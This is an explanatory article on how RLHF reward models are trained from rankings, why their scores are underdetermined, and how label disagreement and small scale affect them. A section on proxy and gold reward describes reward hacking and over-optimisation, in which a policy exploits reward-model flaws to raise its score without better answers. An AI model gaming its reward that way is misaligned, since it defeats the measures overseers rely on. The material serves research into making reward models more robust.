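# Why reward models trained on rankings are fragile, and whether small ones are easier to exploit

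## What is a scalar reward model, and how is it trained?

A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that gives an answer to a prompt a score, which is a single number (a scalar). Developers train it on people's rankings of answers, so that answers people prefer should score higher. They then train a second language model, the policy, to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that predicted the next word of web text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

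Some tasks do not need a reward model, because a program can check a sum or run code against tests. No program can check whether a summary is faithful or advice is helpful, so a person has to judge, but people are too slow to judge every answer the policy writes during training. In an early version of the method, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected about 60,000 human judgements for their summarisation tasks, while the policy wrote about two million answers. The reward model uses the judgements people made to estimate how they would judge answers nobody has looked at. The policy learns from those estimates, including their errors.

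### From a ranking to pairs

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers written by people. For each new prompt, they then sampled four to nine answers and asked one of about 40 contracted labellers to rank them from best to worst. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

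A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If a labeller ranks four answers from best to worst as C, A, D, B, this gives six pairs: C beats A, C beats D, C beats B, A beats D, A beats B, and D beats B. A ranking of nine answers gives 36. Each pair enters the preference data as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example of a preference pair. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The labeller preferred the second answer, which is more current, longer and more cautious, but nothing in the pair shows which property decided the choice.

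Labellers compare answers instead of marking each one out of ten because people struggle to give consistent, fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they tried something similar early on. Comparing two answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one. Even when labellers grade how strongly they prefer an answer, teams mostly discard the strength and keep only the direction of the preference, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to use the strength by training the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was strong, but the Llama 3 team dropped the idea.

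### The score and the loss

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model that already handles the task. They remove the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and replace it with a layer that has one output. The internal state is a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, for example). The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

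The model can produce a score at every token, but training uses only the last one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows a summary of a Reddit post for which the model outputs −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 near the end, and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker, so the summary's score is 0.65.

The labels contain no scores, only winners and losers, so training needs an assumption that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), and the formula becomes

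P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends on the difference between the two scores and on nothing else.

Training then looks for the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with r_w the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the rejected one, the quantity to minimise is

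loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the preference probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the gap were 4, the probability would be 0.98 and the loss 0.02.

| Score gap, r_w − r_l | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
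|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Each training step nudges the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The size of the nudge is proportional to one minus the probability in the middle column, so it is about fifteen times larger at a gap of 1 than at a gap of 4. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly, or only just ranks correctly, therefore have the most effect on training. Liu and colleagues point out that if developers train only the final layer and keep the rest of the language model fixed, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. In practice, developers train all the layers together.

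Adding ten to both scores leaves every entry in the table unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 0.65 does not mean 65 per cent. The zero point is one of several things the loss does not determine, so developers set it by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

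Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, because they share answers. In a ranking of nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one pool, the model trained on the same answers repeatedly and began to memorise them. They switched to processing all the pairs from one ranking together, as a single training example. Most teams make only one pass over the preference data for a similar reason.

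The loss can also be extended to more than two answers. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four, and modelled the probability of picking an answer as its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. The Plackett–Luce model generalises this further by assigning a probability to a complete ranking. With two answers, both reduce to Bradley–Terry.

### Two ways to use the score

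The simpler method is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The policy doesn't change, and all the extra computation happens at the time of use, when the system generates answers that it then discards. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, he calls the method rejection sampling, though other writers use that name for best-of-n itself.

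Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of answers that users see, and there is a standard measure of how far: the KL divergence. Take the answers that come out after optimisation, work out for each how much likelier it is now than under the starting policy, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average. Identical distributions give zero. For best-of-n the answer is a formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use throughout their experiments:

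KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to 0.64 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Because the growth is logarithmic, best-of-n optimizes a score gently, and using it to optimize harder soon takes a lot of computation.

Reinforcement learning pushes harder by changing the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual choice of algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits how much the policy changes at each update. Repeated over many thousands of prompts, the updates can carry the policy a long way from where it started, to kinds of answer that no labeller ever compared. So developers subtract a penalty from the score. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy's reward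 for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy, frozen for reference, would have written it. Averaged over prompts and answers, the objective becomes

maximise: average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the policy multiplies the starting odds between any two answers by exp(score gap / β). If one answer scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore makes the policy almost certain to favor the higher-scoring answer, even when the difference in score is modest or wrong.

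Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training, so that its scores have some basis in the data. As of 2026, most RLHF systems still include such a penalty, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

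Suppose the manager of a call centre wants callers' problems solved. She cannot listen to every call, so she pays staff by the number of calls they close per hour. At first, staff cut the small talk, close more calls and solve more problems. Then somebody discovers that hanging up on difficult callers closes calls even faster. The number of calls closed per hour keeps rising while the number of solved problems falls. The manager finds out only when she calls a sample of customers back.

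Calls closed per hour is the proxy reward, the measure being optimised. In RLHF, the proxy reward is the learned reward model's score. The result of ringing customers back corresponds to the gold reward, the measure that an experimenter treats as true quality. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains proxy reward without serving what the reward was there to measure, such as hanging up on people. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. It is a relation between two curves, so an experimenter can detect it without knowing which behaviour is responsible.

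Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A reward model can predict labellers' choices well on new pairs of ordinary answers and still give a high score to a strange answer that only an optimised policy would write.

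Measuring the gold reward with people is expensive because every point on the curve needs new judgements. Gao and colleagues instead took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised a policy against a proxy. They could compute the gold score at any point during optimisation without collecting more human judgements.

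An obvious weakness of this design is that the gold model is itself trained on rankings, with whatever faults that brings. The experiment therefore measures the difference between two reward models and cannot detect a flaw they share. Even using real labellers would not completely solve this, because human preferences can also fail to measure what people care about, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* concedes.

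### Three meanings of "small scale"

When people say that reward models fail at small scale, "small" can refer to three things. The reward model may have few parameters, in which case it may lack the capacity to represent what labellers care about. It may have been trained on few comparisons, which provide little evidence for distinguishing the reasons for a preference from features that happened to accompany it. Or the policy may be small, which affects the answers it can write, including those that would exploit a fault in the score.

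The size at which a reward model counts as small has increased since 2022, when Gao and colleagues used proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, the largest of which is bigger than any proxy in the earlier study.

Two datasets with the same number of comparisons can differ more than thirtyfold in the number of prompts they cover. The 2026 experiments use 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always 300 per prompt, so they cover 2 to 1,000 prompts. The InstructGPT rankings cover 33,000 prompts with 6 to 36 comparisons each, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million.

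The sizes of the reward model and the policy also tend to change together. Stiennon and colleagues made the two the same size in each of their runs, so a difference between their 1.3-billion and 6.7-billion-parameter systems could come from either. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. To separate the effects of reward model size, policy size and the number of comparisons, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other two fixed, as Gao and colleagues did. They first varied the reward model's size, with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons. Then they varied the number of comparisons with a 12-million-parameter reward model. Finally, they kept that reward model and switched to a 6-billion-parameter policy.

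## What do rankings fail to tell the model?

A ranking records only the order in which a labeller put some answers. The Bradley–Terry model turns that order into scores, which also specify how far apart two answers are and how each compares with answers it was never ranked against. Many sets of scores fit the same rankings equally well. Which set training produces depends partly on incidental details, such as the random initial weights or the step at which training stopped. Some differences between these sets are harmless, but others change what the policy learns to write.

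### A free constant for every prompt

The arbitrary zero point can differ between prompts, because labellers normally compare answers to the same prompt. So if an answer to a cooking question scores 2 and an answer to a legal question scores 1, this does not show that the cooking answer is better. A developer who discards every answer scoring below 0.5, whatever the prompt, is filtering partly on zero points that the rankings do not determine.

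For training the policy, the constant does no harm in theory. The best policy under the KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. A constant f(x) multiplies the top by exp(f(x)/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so it drops out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a method on this formula that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They treat two reward functions that differ only by some f(x) as equivalent, and *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates their result that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Developers can therefore pick whichever constant is convenient. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses one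 that brings the average score for each prompt close to zero, which helps to stabilise training.

Information missing from rankings matters only if the later use of the score depends on it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this argument about rewards that vary at random. Comparisons of average reward cannot reveal how the reward varies around its average, but reinforcement learning mostly uses averages too, so little is lost. Rankings also omit how much better one answer is than another, which reinforcement learning does use.

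### The size of the gap

Suppose a fraction p of labellers prefers answer A to answer B, and the dataset holds many labels for this pair. At a score gap of d, the average loss is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means

d = log(p / (1 − p))

If 73% of labellers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.0. If 60% do, it is about 0.4.

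That number measures how consistently people choose A, which may have little to do with how much better A is. Suppose two answers differ in the dose of a medicine, and the worse one gives ten times the safe amount. Most labellers don't check the dose, and only 60% prefer the safe answer. Another pair differs by an obvious typo, and 99% prefer the clean version. The best-fitting gaps are 0.4 and 4.6, so the typo counts about eleven times as much as the overdose. The first gap would also be 0.4 if the 60% share came from two groups of labellers who want different things.

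Most datasets don't contain the fraction, because each pair gets only one label. The recorded p is then 1, whatever the wider population thinks, so the slope σ(d) − 1 is negative at every gap d. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, and no finite gap minimizes it.

Real reward models do not produce infinite scores, partly because training stops after one pass and partly because the same parameters score every pair. If the model represents a thousand pairs in much the same way and the labels split 600 to 400, it cannot fit them all, so the score gap ends up near the value that predicts a 60% preference. Where the model can tell the pairs apart, the gap instead depends on the learning rate and when training stops.

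Some researchers have changed what the labels record. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) allows for ties, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds ratings to the preference pairs.

### What the scale does to the policy

Multiply every score by a positive number c. The rankings stay the same, and so does the reward model's accuracy on any test that counts how often it puts the better answer first. The training objective becomes

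c × average score − β × KL = c × (average score − (β/c) × KL)

The c outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by c. A reward model with stretched scores therefore weakens the KL penalty even if the coefficient stays the same.

The table shows the effect for two answers that the starting policy is equally likely to write. It assumes that β is 0.5, that the scores fit the labellers' shares exactly, and that training reaches the optimum.

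| Labellers who prefer A | Best-fitting gap | How often the policy picks A | The same, with all scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 84% |
| 73% | 0.99 | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the medicine example, the optimised policy would still give the overdose 31% of the time but print the typo about once in 10,000 answers.

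Developers tune β by trial and error anyway, so they can undo a uniform stretch of the scores, but not an uneven one. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 10, but no choice of β makes the two resulting policies agree. Best-of-n avoids the problem because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the winning answer unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue on these grounds in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to get the order right. Their argument works for sampling methods like best-of-n, but with a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too.

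### When preferences go round in a circle

Sometimes no set of scores fits the labellers' preferences. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. One person can produce such a cycle by judging accuracy in one pair, clarity in the next and tone in the third. Pooling several people's choices can also produce a cycle, even if each person is consistent.

To match all three results, each winner would have to score log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, above the loser. But the three gaps must add up to zero:

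(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Suppose the model fits the first two gaps exactly. Then C scores 1.69 below A, which implies that C beats A only 16% of the time. The true figure is 70%, and the average loss over the three pairs is 0.86. If all three answers have the same score, the model predicts 50% for every pair and the average loss is 0.69. No other scalar scores give a lower loss, because the three gaps must add up to zero and each pair's loss curve bends upwards, so moving the gaps away from zero adds more loss than it removes. These labellers have clear preferences, but labellers who chose at random would have produced the same three scores.

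That is the result if the dataset covers all three pairs equally. If it contains only A against B and B against C, the fit looks perfect, and the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, even though people prefer C. Asking each labeller for a complete ranking, as Ouyang and colleagues did, also hides the problem, because a list from best to worst can't contain a cycle.

### Too few comparisons to pin down the scores

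Most answers used to train a reward model are never compared with each other. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots with the same Bradley–Terry model. The arena data they cite cover 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, the items compared are individual answers, and a typical answer appears in only one comparison. N answers then yield N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. For 100,000 answers, that is 50,000 comparisons when about 1.2 million are needed, ignoring constant factors. If every answer appears in only one pair, the comparisons provide no link between the scores in one pair and those in any other.

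Reward models avoid this problem by computing each score from an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a text, instead of estimating each score separately. A comparison between two answers therefore also helps estimate the scores of similar answers. Statisticians did the same for sports teams in the 1970s, predicting a team's strength from its characteristics. Sun and colleagues prove that the learned gaps between scores approach the true gaps as comparisons accumulate, provided that the embedding is fixed, the true reward is a smooth function of it, and training comes close to the best possible fit. The comparisons still don't determine the additive constant.

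The theorem assumes a fixed embedding, but developers usually train all the layers, so the embedding changes during training. The error bound also shrinks very slowly when the embedding has many dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smooth and regular the true reward is. With 4,096 dimensions and s = 10, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million reduces that term by about 1%. This is an upper limit on the error, so real models may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would.

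The proof also shows that large gaps are harder to estimate than small ones. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability shifts the estimated gap by 0.04 when the probability is near 50%, and by about 0.5 when it is near 98%. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should pair answers of fairly similar quality.

Their experiments complicate that advice. In more than 12,000 runs, they trained small models on embeddings from Gemma and Llama language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The labels came from gold reward models, with simulated mistakes added, and the trained models were tested with best-of-500. When the two answers to a prompt were close in quality, ordinary same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models of little use. Comparing answers to different prompts helped most in those cases. Such comparisons would also determine the free constant for each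 prompt. However, while a gold model can score any answer to any prompt, people may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

Sun and colleagues also replaced Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier, which looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They used the classifier's raw output as the score. It generally did better than Bradley–Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So Bradley–Terry is one of several workable choices, at least for methods that use only the order.

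### Answers unlike the training data

An embedding lets a reward model generalise from one answer to another only to the extent that the two are similar. Suppose one feature feeding the model's final layer detects when an answer repeats its last sentence twenty times, and no answer in the preference data does this. The feature is zero in every training pair, so its weight doesn't affect the loss, and training leaves the weight at its starting value. If an optimised policy then writes an answer in which the feature equals 2, a weight of −5, 0 or 5 changes the score by −10, 0 or +10, and the labels contain no evidence about which is right. Two training runs with different random starting weights can therefore agree on every training pair and still disagree about this answer.

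The same thing happens when two features always change together. A model that puts all its weight on length fits the pair about the South African president as well as one that puts it all on being current. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that, for a linear score, the data identify only the combinations of weights that affect the differences between compared answers. Real features are less tidy, and training also adjusts the layers beneath them, but the score of an answer unlike those compared is still an extrapolation.

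In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models rank answers from chat models absent from their training data. They trained the reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by 17 chat models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They measured agreement with the gold rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.62 on new prompts answered by the same 17 chat models. It scored 0.51 on answers from four new chat models, both on prompts from the training data and on new prompts. The share of pairs in the right order thus fell from about 81% to 75%, and almost all of the drop came from the change in chat models.

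The 17 original models range from the weak Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, while the four new ones are all small chat models. The new models' answers may therefore be closer in quality and harder to rank, which could explain part of the drop.

### How the loss spreads answers apart

Hong and colleagues trace the weakness to the loss. The gap between two answers' rewards is the product of the length of the final layer's weight vector, the distance between the answers' hidden states (the model's internal representations), and how well the line between those states aligns with the weights. In their runs, the length of the weight vector started at about 1 and stayed there. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training has to push the hidden states apart or line them up better with the weights. The distance between preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training, and on unfamiliar data the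 lengths of the hidden states spread over a different range. Hong and colleagues argue that excessive spread in these lengths is the main source of over-optimisation, by which they mean that a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it stalls or declines on new data.

They tested the idea by changing the loss. A version that pushes scores further apart lowered the Llama 1B model's τ on new prompts and new writers from 0.507 to 0.494. A version that stops widening the gap once it reaches a set size raised τ from 0.507 to 0.513. Normalising the scores to remove their magnitude lowered τ the most, to 0.449, so the magnitude evidently holds useful information.

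Their own remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score over all answers in the batch)²

Hong and colleagues describe this as a penalty on outliers, but the formula works less directly. A pair scored +100 and −100 averages zero and incurs no penalty. Differentiating the square gives every answer in the batch the same gradient, proportional to the batch average, whereas the paper's gradient equation uses the individual answer's score instead. The penalty does restrain the constant that can be added to every score without changing the comparisons, because it discourages pairs in which both scores are high or both are low. The measured spread of hidden-state lengths did fall, so the remedy has the intended effect even if the explanation is incomplete.

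The gains vary a great deal. For the Llama 1B model, τ on new prompts and new writers rose from 0.507 to 0.521. For Qwen2.5 1.5B it barely changed, staying at 0.557 after rounding. The advantage over plain Bradley–Terry grew with model size within each family, which suggests that this fault is not confined to small reward models. In reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score stopped improving halfway through training under the plain loss but kept rising under BSR.

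Hong and colleagues also tested BSR on an 8-billion-parameter reward model using RM-Bench, which sorts pairs by difficulty. With λ at 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged (70.1% to 70.0%). This may still be an improvement, because RM-Bench's developers found that the quality of the trained policy correlates best with accuracy on hard pairs and hardly at all with accuracy on easy ones. A policy trained with the λ = 0.001 version wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the plain reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers with a correction for length, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy. The paper's abstract calls this a 7% increase, meaning relative to the 8.4%. The plain reward model was a published checkpoint from another team, so some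 of the difference may come from other details of training.

### Near-identical answers get weak updates

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, look at the same distance from the other side and ask what it does to learning. How hard a training step pushes on the two scores depends only on how wrong the prediction is. How far the model's parameters move also depends on how differently the model represents the two answers. For the final layer, the relation is exact:

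size of update = (1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) × distance between the two hidden states

For the layers below, the distance sets an upper limit on the update, under a smoothness assumption.

When a reward model is equally wrong about two pairs of answers, it learns less from the pair whose hidden states are closer together. A refusal of a harmful request and an answer that complies have little text in common, so their hidden states are far apart. Two computer programs that are identical except for one logical error have nearly the same hidden states. If the programs are a tenth as far apart as the other two answers, and the model's error is the same for both pairs, the programs produce a tenth of the update to the final layer. Their score gap then moves only a hundredth as far, because the small difference between their hidden states also limits the effect of the new weights. Xie and colleagues grouped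 real pairs by prediction error and found that updates within each group grew with distance. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher, the reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest updates.

Their fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches divided by that pair's distance. They tested it on two small models, each trained on two datasets of 80,000 pairs.

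| Base model and data | Reasoning accuracy, plain loss → NormBT | Average accuracy, plain loss → NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% → 80.7% | 72.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% → 76.9% | 75.2% → 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% → 80.7% | 78.6% → 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% → 74.6% | 80.3% → 81.5% |

The improvement appears where the analysis predicts it, although the last model lost two points on chat and one on safety. In best-of-n with up to 402 answers, NormBT also selected answers that a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored higher. But the method is delicate, since without the running average, Gemma's average accuracy on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8%, well below its accuracy with the plain loss.

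Xie and colleagues retested BSR on the same Gemma model and found no gain. It averaged 72.2%, compared with 72.3% for plain Bradley–Terry. This counts against BSR as a general remedy, but it doesn't refute Hong and colleagues, whose clearest results came from larger models and from hard pairs on a different benchmark.

NormBT risks making the model learn more from unreliable labels. It gives extra weight to pairs that the model can hardly tell apart, on the assumption that the labeller saw a decisive difference. That assumption is reasonable when one program works and the other crashes, but when two answers are about equally good, the label may be little better than a coin toss.

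## What happens when labellers disagree or are mistaken?

Labels can mislead a reward model in three ways. A labeller may misread an answer or click the wrong button, and would probably choose differently on a second try. Two labellers may disagree because they have different tastes or values. If one prefers detail and the other prefers brevity, each would make the same choice again. Finally, most labellers may make the same mistake, for example by trusting a confident answer that none of them checks.

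"Sensitive to disagreement" can therefore mean several things, which researchers measure differently. Accidental labelling errors lower the model's accuracy and shrink the gaps between its scores. Differences in taste can lead to scores that go against what one group wants. Shared mistakes may have neither effect, because labellers who make the same mistake still agree, and a model that copies them still predicts their choices well.

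### How often labellers agree

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Labellers in the early projects agreed more often than that, though not by a wide margin. The table gives agreement rates from Stiennon and colleagues, the InstructGPT project, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early Anthropic chatbot.

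| Task | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labellers who produced the training data, with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate group of labellers, with each other | 77% |
| Anthropic chatbot, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

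These rates depend on the instructions and on how close the answers are. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to match the researchers' judgements, while Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful. When comparing summaries, researchers agreed about 65% of the time if both came from the same policy, and about 80% if one was clearly likely to be worse. They agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. Many of their initial differences were therefore not fixed tastes, although discussion can also produce conformity.

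Labellers also disagree often in more recent datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose developers had released only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Labellers disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. A version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

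The rate at which labellers agree doesn't show whether their disagreements come from mistakes or from different preferences. If all labellers have the same preferences but each has a 16% chance of making a mistake on each pair, two of them will agree 73% of the time. Two labellers will also agree 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but a random 16% of labellers hold the opposite preference on each pair. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to show the same people the same pairs again, or ask them for their reasons.

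Zhang and colleagues instead read the pairs that labellers disagreed on and judged what had caused each disagreement, often naming several causes for one pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, labellers split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases, prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%, and outright errors in an answer in only 14% and 24%.

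The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than noise. This is plausible for necklaces, but they inferred it without asking the labellers. When three of the researchers independently classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

### What random slips do to the score

Suppose labellers slip with probability ε, whatever the pair. If a share p of them really prefers answer A, the share of labels favouring A becomes

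p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time (p) but record the wrong choice 20% of the time (ε), the recorded share is 64%, and the best-fitting score gap between the two responses falls from 1.0 to 0.57. The scores keep the same order as long as labellers record the wrong choice less than half the time, but the smaller gaps act like a stronger KL penalty.

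Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general version. If people's estimates of each answer's value vary independently around its average, with the same distribution for every answer, then with enough data the fitted scores rank the answers by average value. Real mistakes are less uniform, because people make more of them when answers take work to check, and this shrinks the score gaps between those answers most. Experimenters often simulate mistakes because it is easy to do. One test of reward model ensembles used 25% label noise, and a scaling experiment used data with 33.6% of the labels changed.

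Labellers' mistakes limit how accurate any reward model can be, but the agreement rate alone does not determine that limit. If labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they agree 73% of the time, and no model can predict more than 73% of individual labels. If every pair splits them 84 to 16, they still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect model would predict 84% of labels. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. They may have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

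When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Extra votes would not help if labellers were choosing at random, so many of those pairs must have had an answer that most people favoured. The team still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs. They also tried cleaning the data, with little success. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones but still worth keeping, and removing the workers who agreed least with others did not help.

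A statistical alternative is to estimate how reliable each labeller is. Liu and colleagues describe models that give every labeller a number b and write the chance of preferring A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × (r_A − r_B))

With a score gap of 1, a labeller with b = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, one with b = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with b = 0 guesses. This works if everyone judges by the same standard and some people judge more carefully than others. But a careful labeller with minority tastes will also disagree with the fitted scores, and the model can account for that only by giving them a low or even negative b, which treats their preferences as unreliability. Using a single b for each person also assumes that they are equally reliable on every topic, so newer models let b vary with the type of prompt.

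### When the labels contradict the reward model

A reward model can fail to reproduce the labels it was trained on. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a small open reward model with 435 million parameters, which the OpenAssistant project had trained on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's data and on three other datasets. On 26% of the Anthropic pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the labeller had rejected. An earlier version, trained without the Anthropic data, did so on 43%. Training on the Anthropic data corrected many pairs, but on 8% of all pairs the model went from agreeing with the labeller to disagreeing.

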